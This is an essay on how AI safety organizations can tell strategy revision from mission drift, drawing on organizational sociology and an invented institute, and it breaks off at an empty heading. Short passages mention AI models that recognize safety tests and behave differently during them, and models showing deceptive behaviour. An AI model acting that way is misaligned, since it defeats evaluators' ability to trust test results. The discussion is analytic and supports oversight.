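# How AI safety organizations change strategy when their assumptions about the threat fail

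## What these organizations assumed, and how to tell revision from drift

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including the loss of human control over it. Since 2000, researchers, donors and entrepreneurs have founded more than a hundred organizations to work on the problem. The founders made assumptions about who was likely to build dangerous AI, why that builder would be careless, and how much it would cost to respond. Two of these assumptions failed badly. Safety work came to need far more money than the founders had planned for, and some organizations founded to guard against a reckless leader in the race to build AI came to lead that race.

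When an organization's assumptions about the threat fail, it has to change something. The change is a *strategy revision* if the organization adopts new means because the evidence has changed and still serves its founding goal. It is *mission drift* if the organization's actual priorities move away from that goal, usually towards whatever brings in resources. The two can look identical at the time, and people inside the organization may sincerely believe they are revising the strategy when they are drifting from the mission.

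### Research groups, evaluators and companies

A safety-motivated organization is one whose stated purpose is to reduce the dangers of advanced AI, whether or not it builds any. Many are research groups funded by donations. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimated that about 1,100 people worked full time at safety organizations in 2025, up from 400 in 2022. Most of the technical organizations it lists have ten or fewer staff. Commenters thought the estimate of 1,100 was too low because it leaves out people who do safety work at organizations not labeled as safety organizations.

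These organizations get their money from a few funders. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025, and the next largest funder, Longview Philanthropy, gave about $60 million, according to partly guessed figures in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. The research group Epoch AI lists a $22.7 million grant from Coefficient Giving in October 2026 on its *Support Us* page. According to *Understanding and combating mission drift in social enterprises*, heavy dependence on one provider is a known cause of drift in such enterprises.

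Evaluators test AI models that other people build. One of them, the nonprofit METR, studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced systems. The remaining organizations build AI themselves, on the theory that careful people should be among those building it. OpenAI and Anthropic are the best known, and both are now *frontier developers*, companies that build the most capable current models.

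### From a threat model to a budget

A *threat model* is an organization's account of what could go wrong, who would cause it and how. The organization's strategy follows from this account, because knowing the cause of a danger suggests where to intervene. The strategy then determines what staff, computing power and access the organization needs.

METR's reasoning starts from the possibility that AI systems might become broadly more capable than people and pursue goals that conflict with human interests. Hardly anyone wants that, but decision-makers might not see it coming, or might see it and fail to coordinate. To provide evidence of the danger, METR measures what AI systems can do and whether developers could catch and contain actions that no human intended. This work requires people who know the latest safety research, and METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, has written that it must compete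 for them directly with the AI companies. It also requires access to the companies' models. Each of these steps is reasonable, but together they have made METR dependent on the companies it studies. It accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers, but it relies on large amounts of free model use that the companies provide.

Acting on the same reasoning is much more expensive for a company that builds AI. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that a safety-minded institution has to work with frontier models, because the most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level and some safety methods work only on large models. It concedes that such research could hasten the dangerous technology. OpenAI wrote in its 2018 Charter that it expected to need "substantial resources", but did not specify how much it would need.

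An invented example shows where such a chain can break. The founders of an institute called Northgate expect a large technology company to build human-level AI in about fifteen years and release it too early because a rival is close behind. That company is Northgate's *expected adversary*, the actor whose recklessness the strategy must counter. The founders expect disaster to come from the system picking up unintended goals that nobody has the tools to detect. Northgate therefore sets out to make those tools and give them away. Tools that work only on weak models would convince no one, so it has to test them on models close to the best. Two donors can cover the annual cost of $2 million for ten researchers and $3 million for computing.

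Suppose the price of computing for a near-best model now rises a hundredfold. Northgate would need $302 million a year, about three-quarters of what Coefficient Giving gave to the whole field in 2025. The threat model still holds, since the large company is as careless as before and the fault as well hidden, but Northgate's strategy no longer fits its resources. Northgate could work on small models and accept that its results may not carry over. It could ask the large company for access, and so depend on the company it distrusts. It could close and pass its remaining money to someone else. Or it could sell a product, take on investors and pay for computing out of revenue. Any of these might be right, but only the last would make Northgate larger, its staff richer and its founders more important, so it deserves closer scrutiny than the others.

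Suppose Northgate sells a product and does well. Ten years later its model is the best in the world, and three competitors hurry to match every release. Northgate has become the kind of company its founders feared, a leader with a rival close behind and strong reasons to release early. This time the threat model itself was wrong about who would cause the harm, and that failure is easier to overlook than the first because it doesn't lead to unpaid bills.

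The founders could slow down, or let outsiders inspect Northgate on the terms they would once have demanded for the adversary. They could argue that their own people make Northgate's lead safer than anyone else's, which may be true, though the adversary would have made the same argument. Or they could name a new adversary, perhaps a less careful company or a foreign government, since they can nearly always find one. One check is to remove the name from the original description of the adversary and see which features fit Northgate.

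### Legal forms

Who could stop Northgate from making any of these moves depends in part on its legal form.

A charity has no owners and cannot sell shares, which protects its purpose but limits how much money it can raise. Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, notes that board members of a tax-exempt charity cannot take a share of its earnings. State attorneys general can intervene to ensure that charitable assets serve their intended purpose.

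To get round that limit, a charity can set up a for-profit subsidiary and keep control of it. Investors buy a claim on the subsidiary's profits but typically get no seat on the charity's board and no vote on its members. OpenAI took this route in 2019. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*, the structure was meant to keep profit motives from pushing OpenAI into risky development decisions. The structure is vulnerable when the company needs more funding, because investors without a vote can still refuse to provide it or attach conditions. In late 2024, OpenAI's investors made their money repayable as debt unless the company restructured.

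A *public benefit corporation*, or PBC, is like an ordinary for-profit company in most respects, but its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company materially affects and a public benefit named in its charter. The standard version is in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, and Delaware matters because most large American companies incorporate there. Directors of a conventional Delaware company may consider other people's interests only to the extent that doing so helps stockholders, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026). In July 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery held that PBC directors who approve a change of control need not maximize value for stockholders. No court had previously settled this point, according to the law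 firm Wachtell Lipton (2026).

The law gives PBC directors wide discretion. A board that wants to put safety first has a real defence against its investors, but the law does little to stop a board with other plans. Under the Delaware Code, a director meets the balancing duty if the decision is informed, disinterested and one that some person of sound judgment would approve. People whom the company harms cannot sue over the balance. Only stockholders can, and they need at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. The company must report to its stockholders on the public benefit every two years, but it need not publish the report. Since 2020, according to Cooley, Delaware has not required a supermajority of stockholders to approve becoming a PBC or ceasing to be one.

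The fourth form, the *purpose trust*, can be added to a company. It serves an aim, whereas an ordinary trust holds property for particular people, who can take the trustees to court. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, describe the one they helped to draft, whose trustees can elect some of Anthropic's directors through a special class of shares with very little financial value. Because an aim cannot go to court, the company and groups of large, long-standing stockholders can sue the trustees instead. Under the 2023 terms, a large enough majority of stockholders could also alter the trust without the trustees' consent.

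### Five questions

Scholars disagree about what counts as drift. Grimes, Williams and Zhao, in *Anchors Aweigh* (2019), define it as a gap that outsiders perceive between what an organization does and what they take it to be. Under this definition, one audience may see betrayal where another sees sensible adaptation, and the change may even leave the organization better off. Varendh-Mansson, Wry and Szafarz (2020), in *Anchors Aweigh?*, object that this blurs drift with strategic change. Earlier work had used the word only for a slow, unintended process that people often recognize only in retrospect. The older usage suits safety organizations better, provided it allows that each step can be deliberate, voted on and publicly announced, even though nobody ever decides on the overall change.

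Varendh-Mansson and colleagues also note that drift is hard to identify when an organization has merged several goals into one, because there is no fixed goal to measure it against. If a nanotechnology startup shifts towards scientific research, observers could see this as either drift from its commercial aim or an investment in later products. The same problem arises for an AI company whose founders believe that safety and commercial success go together, since almost any growth can be described as safety work.

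The following questions help sort such cases. They are an informal tool made for the histories below, and nobody has validated them.

1. Did the organization state the condition for the change in advance?
2. Does the evidence it cites bear on the threat model?
3. Would the same evidence have changed the strategy if the change had cost money?
4. Who gains?
5. Did an equally strong check replace the one it removed?

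A condition that people write down early is more trustworthy than a reason they find later, because when they write it they don't yet know which answer will suit them. AI developers use a format for this called the *if-then commitment*, under which certain protections must be in place if a model reaches a given capability. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) is a primer on it. Northgate could have written in its first year that it would stop testing on near-best models once computing cost more than $10 million.

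Organizations often give vaguer notice. The evaluator Apollo Research (2026) had said publicly since 2023 that it might one day become a public benefit corporation, and in January 2026 it announced the change. That was fair warning, but it did not specify what would trigger the change. In *Our principles*, from April 2026, OpenAI promises to be open about when, how and why its principles change, which means explaining a change afterwards. Where an organization recorded no conditions in advance, *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* suggests asking what conditions one would have written some years ago. The post's example for 2020 is a commitment to pause AI development if models show deceptive or misaligned behaviour, as they since have. The exercise is useful but easy to rig, because the critic chooses the condition with the same hindsight the organization has.

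It is easy to confuse evidence about costs with evidence about danger. Northgate's computing bill is a good reason to look for new funding, but it has no bearing on whether a leading company would release an unsafe system. If Northgate's estimate of that danger falls in the same year as its bill rises, something other than evidence is probably responsible. In 2023, Anthropic said what kind of finding would change its strategy. Proof that safety techniques cannot prevent catastrophe would oblige it to sound the alarm, and milder versions of that finding would oblige it to support a halt while research caught up. It also warned that the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist. Decisive evidence of the worst scenarios could therefore come too late to use.

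One way to test whether an organization treats evidence evenly is to ask whether it would also make a change that costs it money. Suppose a study finds that safety research needs larger models, and Northgate raises funds to buy the computing. We would want to know whether Northgate would have returned the money if an equally good study had found that small models were enough. Nobody can answer that for a single decision, but over several years one can look for changes that hurt the organization. Apollo Research said it became a PBC because of growing demand for its work, the need for scale, and its expectation that AI safety will be a large market. These reasons may all be true, but they all favour a bigger Apollo, so they cannot show how it would treat evidence that it should be smaller.

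The question of who gains is the easiest to ask and the easiest to overrate. Ought, a nonprofit that did alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), spun off its research assistant Elicit as a public benefit corporation in 2023. Elicit later raised $22 million at a valuation of $100 million. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research Notes* raises the question of how donors felt about having paid for the research behind a for-profit company. A commenter who is a friend of Elicit's founders replied that Ought had spent about $10 million in total and had recovered about $8 million by selling its Elicit shares, which Ought's independent board can now spend on the original mission. If those figures are right, the founders gained and the charity lost little. Private gain doesn't prove drift by itself, but it is a reason to check the other answers more carefully.

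A check counts only if somebody can use it against the wishes of the people it restrains. If Northgate replaces a board that could dismiss its director with a more distinguished advisory panel, it has a weaker check than before. Apollo Research reserved one of its three board seats for a "mission director", who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission above other considerations. It plans a second such seat when the board grows to six. The mission director is guaranteed a hearing, but the other two directors can still outvote them. Counting procedures doesn't show whether an organization's checks work either. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026), which draws on three technological disasters, argues that an organization can complete every safety process and still drift towards failure, because the drift happens through those same processes.

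Even clear answers to all five questions would leave some doubt, because nobody can observe what would have happened if an organization had chosen differently. Had Northgate stayed small, a more careless company might have led the race, or the race might have been slower with one fewer competitor. Northgate's directors will believe the first and its critics the second, and years without a disaster would be consistent with both. The questions can also mislead, since an organization may faithfully keep to a foolish condition, and founders may grow rich from a decision that was right. The closest available comparison is with another organization that faced the same costs and chose differently, though the two will have differed in other ways too. A series of decisions is better evidence than a single change that happens to bring in money. If ten changes in a row go in that same direction, each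 with a good reason, they are hard to attribute to the evidence, because evidence about such an uncertain technology should sometimes point the other way.

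## How organizations lose sight of their goals, and how funders steer them

An organization can drift from its purpose through a series of decisions even when everyone who votes for them is sincere. Sociologists call it *goal displacement* when means such as growth, rules or survival gradually replace the goal they should serve. Robert Michels, Robert Merton and Philip Selznick developed the idea between 1911 and 1949 by studying a socialist party, government offices and a public power agency. In the 1970s other scholars began to study how much the people who control an organization's money and other necessities also control its behaviour.

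### Leaders who live off the organization

Michels had once stood for parliament as a candidate of the German Social Democratic Party, then the largest and richest socialist party in the world. The party demanded democracy for Germany, yet a small group ran it, and he wanted to know why. His explanation in *Oligarchy*, an excerpt from his 1911 book on political parties, starts from a practical difficulty. Ten thousand members cannot meet in one place, hear a speaker and settle a dispute, so they have to delegate the work.

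At first, members closely control their delegates. Leagues of Italian farm workers required a chief to win four-fifths of the votes and opened their accounts to any member. A representative needed written authority signed by every member before he could negotiate over wages. Many early English unions chose delegates in rotation or by lot. These arrangements stopped working once the job demanded knowledge of law and finance and skill in public speaking, and the parties began to train officials. The socialist party's school in Berlin had 141 students in 1910–11, of whom 52 were already veterans of the labour movement and 49 got posts in it as soon as the course ended. The other 40 went back to manual labour, and Michels noticed that people in their position tended to resent the party for it.

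Trained officials are hard to replace, and Michels considered this the main source of their power. Members who dislike a leader's decision hesitate to dismiss him because nobody else knows the work. A leader can exploit their hesitation by offering to resign. In May 1906, 24 of the 27 socialist deputies in the Italian parliament resigned their seats after a disagreement with ordinary party members over a general strike. All but three won re-election.

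Salaries also give officials a personal reason to keep the organization going, because a full-time official who loses his post loses his income and standing, while an unpaid organizer still has his trade. Hugo Drochon, in *Robert Michels, the iron law of oligarchy and dynamic democracy* (2020), describes how such officials stop sharing the lives of the workers they represent, become loyal to the party itself and put its survival first. Michels thought this happened even to people with the best intentions. He later argued that Europe's socialist parties did not oppose the First World War, despite their doctrine, because they depended on their national states for their existence.

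Michels concluded that "who says organization, says oligarchy" and called this a sociological law, but his evidence was too narrow to support one. He relied heavily on one party, and his own experience of it came from Marburg, where craftsmen dominated a small local branch and the printers among them deferred to university men like him. Max Weber, his mentor, objected in a letter of December 1910 that power is not always conservative, since the Jacobins had used it to make a revolution. Weber also doubted that the interests of leaders and members must clash. Drochon explains that the rank and file wanted the party to turn from revolution to improving living conditions, so its leaders may have been following their members when Michels thought they were betraying them.

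Weber's objection affects how to tell drift from revision. Michels measured the party against its official doctrine, which many of the people it existed to serve may never have held. An AI safety organization usually has no members who could settle such a question. It works on behalf of a public that has mostly never heard of it, so few people can contradict its leaders about what the public needs. Michels hoped that education and competition between rival groups of leaders would soften the tendency he described. Neither remedy has an obvious counterpart in an institute with ten staff and a founder whom donors consider irreplaceable.

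### Rules that become ends

*Bureaucratic Structure and Personality*, a 1940 article by the American sociologist Merton, describes how goal displacement can occur among ordinary officials, without ambitious leaders. A large office can function only if its staff act predictably, so it trains them to follow the rules exactly and rewards them with promotion and a pension. They come to value compliance for its own sake. When a case arises that the rule-makers never imagined, the staff apply the rule even though doing so defeats its purpose.

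One of his examples was Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew Richard Byrd over the South Pole in 1929. Balchen had applied for American citizenship, which required five years of continuous residence in the United States. Officials decided that he had interrupted his residence by going to Antarctica. They were not seeking power or neglecting their duty. They could not treat Byrd's base as American soil, even though Balchen had gone there on an American expedition, aboard a ship flying the American flag.

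Safety procedures can fail in the same way. A developer might require its staff to run a fixed set of tests before every release because those tests once revealed dangerous abilities. If later models can recognize the tests and behave differently during them, a pass becomes weak evidence of safety, but staff still need one to release the model, and their managers still count passes. Even so, staff should not be free to ignore any rule they think has lost its point, because they could then also ignore rules that are expensive to follow, which a commitment made in advance should prevent. The developer needs to make someone responsible for checking whether the rule still works, and that person should not gain from dropping it.

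### The price of local support

Selznick studied an organization that gave up some of its aims to protect others. Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 to control floods, generate electricity and develop one of the poorest regions of the United States. Private power companies fought it from the start, and as a federal agency it might also face local resistance. So the TVA made it a policy to work through existing local institutions, which its leaders presented as democracy at the grass roots.

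In agriculture, the policy meant handing much of the program to the state agricultural colleges and their advisers. They had close ties to the American Farm Bureau Federation, a lobby in which better-off farmers had the most influence. Selznick traced the consequences in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949). People who shared the colleges' outlook came to control the TVA's own agricultural work. The TVA then sided with the colleges against other federal agencies, including the Farm Security Administration, which helped poor and tenant farmers. It also backed away from a policy of publicly owning a protective belt of land around its reservoirs. In exchange, it gained influential local supporters who helped defend its electricity program against opponents.

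Selznick called this *cooptation*, which means bringing outsiders into an organization's leadership or policy-making to avert a threat. According to *Institutionalization*, a guide to his work from Talking About Organizations, the outsiders may receive power or only its burdens. A company that appoints its critics to an advisory panel may share only the burdens, since the critics now have to answer for decisions they can't change. The TVA gave outsiders actual power, and did so much less visibly.

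It is hard to say whether the bargain was a bad one, because the TVA might have lost the dams as well as the farm program if it had fought the Farm Bureau. Selznick did not condemn every compromise of this kind. In a talk fifty years after the book appeared, summarized in *On Sustaining Research Agendas* (Hirsch, Baol and colleagues, 2015), he warned against letting cooptation compromise *too many* of an organization's goals. Richard Colignon's reanalysis, *Power Plays* (SUNY Press), attributes the TVA's early development to political conflict within the New Deal and to "ruthless domination". If Colignon is right, the people who lost these arguments knew they were in a fight, and "drift" understates what happened to their goals.

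An AI evaluator could strike a similar bargain with the developers whose models it tests, leaving out the tests they find most awkward so that it keeps the access it needs for the rest. It could defend each omission, and its published work would still look thorough to anyone who did not know which tests it had dropped.

### A charity that succeeded

The National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis faced a difficulty caused by success. Franklin Roosevelt founded it in 1938 to defeat polio. It raised small donations from the public through a campaign called the March of Dimes and, according to the March of Dimes' own history, spent the next 17 years funding the search for a vaccine. In April 1955, Jonas Salk's vaccine was declared effective. The foundation still had a national network of volunteers and a famous name, but polio was about to become rare.

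David Sills of Columbia University studied those volunteers for his 1957 book *The Volunteers*. According to Engage's *Volunteers, the March of Dimes, and the Fight Against Polio*, the foundation ultimately had to face the question of what becomes of volunteers' energy and devotion once they have done the job. Sills argued that an organization can move on to a new goal without betraying the old one, which he called the *succession of goals*. He contrasted this with the Woman's Christian Temperance Union, which kept campaigning against alcohol after the repeal of U.S. Prohibition in 1933 and lost much of its influence.

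In January 1958 Eleanor Roosevelt praised the foundation in her newspaper column, *My Day*, for treating its achievements as a beginning. Later that year its president, Basil O'Connor, prepared to announce a new program whose plans, he said, had been "many years in the making". By then, Time's *Dimes, Right Wheel!* reported, people had been speculating loudly about what the foundation would do. It chose arthritis and birth defects. *Toward Greater Victories*, a newspaper report on the new program, reported that the foundation also promised to keep helping polio patients for as long as they needed care.

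There are good reasons to call the change a revision. Donors could see it and stop giving if they disliked it, and the foundation did not abandon the patients they had already given to help. The choice of the new goal is more puzzling. Mary Lasker, who campaigned for medical research, recalled in an oral history at Columbia University that in 1955 O'Connor had called mental health the greatest single problem facing Americans and said the foundation was considering work in that field. Lasker urged him to go ahead and never found out why he decided otherwise. She favored mental health, so she is not a neutral witness, but her account suggests that the foundation decided to continue well before it chose a new goal.

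Closing was also an option, and it is worth considering whenever an organization's original task disappears. A safety group that wrote its research plan for one kind of AI system may find that nobody builds that kind any more. It can reasonably look for another problem, but its donors should then ask whether a group with its staff and skills would be their first choice to work on that problem if they were starting from scratch.

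### Staying with a failed plan

Barry Staw's experiment *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976) is a reason to doubt the inference, easily drawn from Michels and Selznick, that a faithful organization changes as little as possible. Staw asked 240 business students to play the financial vice president of an invented company. Some of them chose which of its two main divisions would receive $10 million for research and development. They then read how the divisions had performed in the following years. The chosen division had done well in half the cases and badly in the other half. Finally, they divided a further $20 million between the two divisions.

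The remaining students read that another executive had made the first choice, saw either good or bad results, and divided the $20 million. Staw could therefore compare people who had made a choice that failed with people who had inherited one.

Students who were responsible for a failed choice gave the failing division about $13 million of the $20 million. Those who had inherited the same failure gave it about $9 million. When the first choice had turned out well, students who had made it gave the division about $9 million, and those who had not gave it about $8 million. The students who inherited the failure saw the same bad results as those who caused it, so bad results alone cannot explain the pattern. Staw's explanation was that people put more money into a losing course to justify themselves, because a later success would prove that they had been right to start it.

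Later attempts to replicate the finding have had uneven results. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, lists a failed replication by Białek and colleagues (2021) and a mixed one by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2022). *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), which was preregistered, found partial support. The effect of personal responsibility is probably real in some conditions, but a $4 million gap in one classroom exercise is not a reliable measure of its size. Students spending imaginary money also have less to justify than a founder who has worked on a theory for ten years.

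Staw's explanation implies that someone new should decide whether a project continues. Most earlier research had used students, so Dunegan, Barton and Duchon tested this advice in a working organization in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, and found conditional support for it. They found no support for another recommendation they tested, reducing the risk attached to a project's failure.

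Founders of a safety organization resemble Staw's responsible students. Suppose a research institute has spent eight years on a mathematical theory of safe AI, and the AI systems that companies build turn out to work quite differently. If its founders fund a ninth year, both they and outsiders may admire the decision as loyalty to the mission. A company that raised billions by arguing that careful builders make the race safer could escalate in the same way, with its leaders responding to each sign that the race is getting worse by building faster. In both cases, the evidence for the threat model needs a fresh review, ideally by someone who did not write the model.

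### Who controls what an organization needs

Even sincere founders with a sound plan depend on other people for money, staff and equipment. In *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik argued that whoever controls the resources an organization needs to survive gains power over what it does. By this theory, known as *resource dependence theory*, anyone trying to explain an organization's behaviour should study its suppliers and funders as closely as its leaders.

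A resource holder's power over an organization depends first on how important the resource is. Pfeffer and Salancik distinguished the resource's share of everything the organization takes in from how badly the organization would fare without it. Electricity may be a tiny part of an office's spending, but the office cannot work without it. The holder's power also depends on how much discretion it has over who gets the resource and on what terms. A foundation that can refuse to renew a grant without giving reasons has far more discretion than a government office that must pay every applicant who meets a legal test. Finally, threatening to withdraw the resource gives the holder little power if the organization can get it elsewhere.

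Funding is only one way an organization can depend on others. The evaluator METR refuses AI companies' money but cannot test without their models. Each company decides whether to grant access, and no one else can supply its unreleased models. Under Pfeffer and Salancik's theory, this gives the companies considerable power over METR. METR has some power too, since a developer that wants the public to believe its safety claims may need a credible outsider to examine them. Power in the theory depends on the balance of need, so a supplier that needs its customer just as much cannot dictate terms.

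An organization can respond to dependence on a funder in several ways, each with a drawback. Suppose the largest donor to Northgate, the invented research institute, dislikes its criticism of a company she admires. Northgate can comply by softening its reports, but this gives her reason to ask again. It can diversify by finding other donors, but this takes up the director's time, and the new donors will have wishes of their own. It can also merge with a larger institute that has an endowment, which would end its dependence on the donor but also its existence as a separate organization.

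Northgate can also offer her a seat on its board. She would learn why the criticism matters and gain a stake in the institute's reputation, and she might well become its defender. But she would also see the critical reports before publication and could argue against them to the board, which approves the director's salary. This is Selznick's cooptation again, from the perspective of the organization that proposes it.

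Dependence also shifts power between the people inside an organization. In a 1974 study of departments at the University of Illinois, Salancik and Pfeffer found that departments that brought in more outside grants had more power in the university and used it to get more than their share of scarce internal funds. The finding suggests that as an AI company comes to rely on revenue, the staff who earn it will gain influence over the staff who study risks, even if no investor demands it. This is one reason to watch budgets as well as boards in a *hybrid organization*, which pursues a social mission and commercial income within one structure.

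### Measuring how concentrated the funding is

Researchers often measure a lack of alternatives with the *Herfindahl index*, which economists devised to describe how far a few firms dominate a market. For an organization with *n* funders, one squares each funder's share of its income and adds up the squares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The index is 1 when a single funder provides all the money and falls towards 0 as the money is spread across many small funders. Squaring the shares gives the large ones most of the weight, which fits because losing a large funder does far more damage than losing a small one.

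Suppose a third donor joins Northgate's original two, and the three give $3 million, $1 million and $1 million of its $5 million annual income. Their shares are 60, 20 and 20 per cent, so the index is 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.44. If four donors gave $1.25 million each, it would be 4 × 0.0625 = 0.25. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal funders that would produce the same concentration, so Northgate's three donors are equivalent to about 2.3 equal ones. If the largest left, Northgate would lose $3 million, as much as its whole computing budget. With four equal donors, losing one would take away a quarter of its income, which would be painful but leave time to find a replacement.

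These figures are right only if the donors decide independently. If two of the four equal donors always follow the same adviser, they act as a single donor with a 50 per cent share, and the index rises from 0.25 to 0.375. The index also excludes anything the organization receives for free. An evaluator with twenty equal donors would have an index of 0.05 even if one company controlled its access to the only model worth testing.

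The same calculation can be applied roughly to the whole field. The 2025 figures, which are partly guesses, are $400 million from Coefficient Giving and $60 million from Longview Philanthropy, and the index for those two funders alone is about 0.77. Including smaller donors lowers it, but a group that needs a large grant and fails to convince Coefficient Giving has few other funders to ask.

### What tests of the theory have found

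The broadest test of the theory is a meta-analysis by Drees and Heugens (2013), which statistically pooled many earlier studies. It confirmed the theory's central prediction that organizations respond to dependence by merging and by forming alliances, joint ventures and shared directorships. Organizations with these arrangements also tended to have more autonomy and legitimacy. Much of the pooled research covers companies and their trading partners, so it is better evidence for Pfeffer and Salancik's account of how organizations cope with dependence than for the idea that funders alter a mission.

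Diversifying income is the remedy that boards most often recommend to nonprofits. Hung and Hager (2019) pooled 258 estimates from 40 studies and found that nonprofits with more varied sources of income were in slightly better financial health. The association may be small because each new source costs money to win and manage, an expense that an organization with one loyal funder avoids. Financial health is also different from independence, and a nonprofit might accept a slightly weaker budget to be able to refuse a funder's request.

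The clearest numbers on how funding relates to findings come from medicine. A Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues (2017) compared drug and medical device studies sponsored by manufacturers with studies that had other sponsors. The manufacturers' studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Standard checks of study quality did not account for the difference. A sponsor can influence a result without falsifying anything, for example by choosing a weak treatment for comparison or by leaving an unwelcome study unpublished. The review was not designed to test resource dependence theory, and manufacturers may also sponsor products that are more likely to work. Even so, it gives AI evaluators good reason to refuse developers' money and to decide for themselves what to measure and publish.

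Other tests have weakened parts of the theory. Pfeffer reported in 1972 that American companies tended to merge with companies in the industries they traded with most, as one would expect if companies merged to escape dependence. Finkelstein (1997) repeated the analysis with better data and methods and found a much weaker effect. Casciaro and Piskorski (2005) then separated how much two parties need each other from how unequal their need is, which earlier researchers had not distinguished. Among public companies in the United States between 1985 and 2000, mutual need made mergers more likely and unequal need made them less likely. The stronger party profits from its position and has little reason to give it up. A small institute that badly needs a large developer's models should therefore not count on a merger that protects its mission.

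Funders do not always silence the organizations they pay. Chaves, Stephens and Galaskiewicz (2004) examined whether government money made American religious congregations and nonprofits in Minneapolis–St. Paul less politically active. Those with government funding were at least as active as the others, possibly because they had more reason to care what the government did. Theories of external control can easily lead one to overlook that dependence may give organizations a motive to press their funder.

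In a 1999 review of research on nonprofits' income, Froelich concluded that private donations and government grants tended to displace nonprofits' goals more than commercial income did, which is awkward for critics of commercial AI companies. Most customers only want the product, while donors and officials have opinions about what a charity should be doing. This suggests Northgate might keep more control over its research by selling software than by pleasing a single wealthy donor. But the charities in Froelich's review did not have to raise billions of dollars from investors, who expect a return on the whole enterprise and can withhold the next round of money if they dislike its direction. That pressure is closer to what the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call *amoral drift*, the erosion of a company's social aims under market pressure and weak legal protection.

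## Organizations that combine a mission with a business

Selling to customers may leave an organization freer than depending on a donor, but it adds a second standard of success. Hot Bread Kitchen, a New York bakery that Battilana, Lee and colleagues (2012) describe in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, sells bread and trains the low-income immigrant women who bake it for management jobs in the food industry. If it cut the training one year to save money, its finances would improve at the expense of its mission. More than twenty years of research on such hybrids provides the best available evidence on whether an organization can support itself through sales and still serve the purpose its founders gave it.

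### Why hybrids are unstable

*The governance of social enterprises* (Ebrahim, Battilana and Mair, 2014) describes two accountability problems that hybrids face. They must answer for two kinds of performance and to several groups whose interests may conflict.

In *Cracking the organizational challenge of pursuing joint social and financial goals*, Battilana (2018) explains that social performance is much harder to measure than financial performance. Accountants have standard ways to measure profit, but measures of social good are newer and harder to compare, partly because it is often uncertain what caused an improvement. She and her colleagues studied French companies that hire and train the long-term unemployed. Trainees gain work experience on the production line while earning revenue for the company. Time with a social worker earns no revenue, but it may solve a housing problem that would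 have made a trainee lose her next job. In some of these companies, social workers and commercial staff opposed each other so strongly that they risked paralyzing the organization.

The groups with a claim on a hybrid organization also differ in power. Investors can withhold money and customers can stop buying. Beneficiaries who pay nothing can do neither, so they rely on staff and directors who choose to defend their interests.

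Much therefore depends on whether the customers are also the beneficiaries. In an *integrated* hybrid, a single activity serves both the mission and the business (Wolf and Mair, 2019, *Governance in integrated hybrid organizations*). A microfinance lender, which makes very small loans to poor people, earns interest from the borrowers it exists to help. A *differentiated* hybrid has separate activities for each goal. The Belgian charity Mobile School provides educational materials to children who live on the streets and cannot pay for them. Its founder, Arnoud Raskin, set up a consulting business, Streetwize, to fund the charity, and he saw a risk that the two would become disconnected organizations.

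Integration seems to remove the conflict, since every extra sale also does some good. But all growth then looks like progress, even though a lender can grow while moving away from its mission, by raising its prices or seeking out wealthier borrowers. Integration also leaves managers with hard choices. When more borrowers defaulted than the Brazilian lender Avante had expected, its managers had to choose between charging their poor clients more and accepting a lower profit. Battilana writes that they kept interest rates down, and that new mobile technology raised profitability in the following months. A lender with no such technology on the way might have chosen differently.

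### Two Bolivian lenders

Employees bring ideas about what counts as success from their previous jobs, and hardly any have worked at an organization that combines a mission with a business. Two lenders in Bolivia responded to this problem in opposite ways.

In 1992 a Bolivian nonprofit that could not keep up with demand for loans spun off its lending into a commercial bank, Banco Solidario (BancoSol). The bank needed people who understood finance and people who understood poor borrowers, so it hired bankers and social workers and planned to train them to work together. Its first chief executive, Francisco Otero, spoke of "converting social workers into bankers and bankers into social workers". But the two groups came to resent each other and fought so often that the bank could hardly operate.

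Caja de Ahorro y Préstamo Los Andes opened three years later, after watching what happened at BancoSol. It hired college graduates with almost no work experience and trained them as loan officers itself. Their pay depended on both the number and the quality of the loans they made. This approach slowed growth at first but lasted better, and Battilana, Lee and colleagues report that BancoSol later adopted something similar. BancoSol got a new chief executive in 2000, and within five years it had become the leading Latin American bank for very small businesses, according to Caballero, Melgarejo and Ogliastri (2016), in *Banco Solidario S.A.*

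Battilana and Dorado's *Building Sustainable Hybrid Organizations* (2010) compared BancoSol and Los Andes and concluded that a new type of hybrid needs a common identity that balances its two purposes. It found that hiring and training are crucial early ways to create that identity, but that they only partly reduce the tension between the purposes. The comparison is only suggestive, because Los Andes had the advantage of learning from BancoSol's mistakes and the two lenders may have differed in many ways besides hiring. Pinz's *Organizing logic multiplicity in hybrid organizations* (2024) draws on a comparison of seven Bolivian and seven Peruvian nonprofit lenders and also emphasizes a shared culture as a source of stability.

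A hybrid organization can be stable and still drift from its mission. Hiring everyone from the same sector reduces conflict but makes drift more likely, because employees slip back into the habits of their old jobs. Recruits straight from college have no such habits, but they learn what the mission means from their employer, so they may have no other standard to judge by if the employer's idea of it changes. BancoSol's quarrels were damaging, but they also ensured that someone would object if either the mission or the business began to crowd out the other.

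### Did microfinance lenders abandon the poor?

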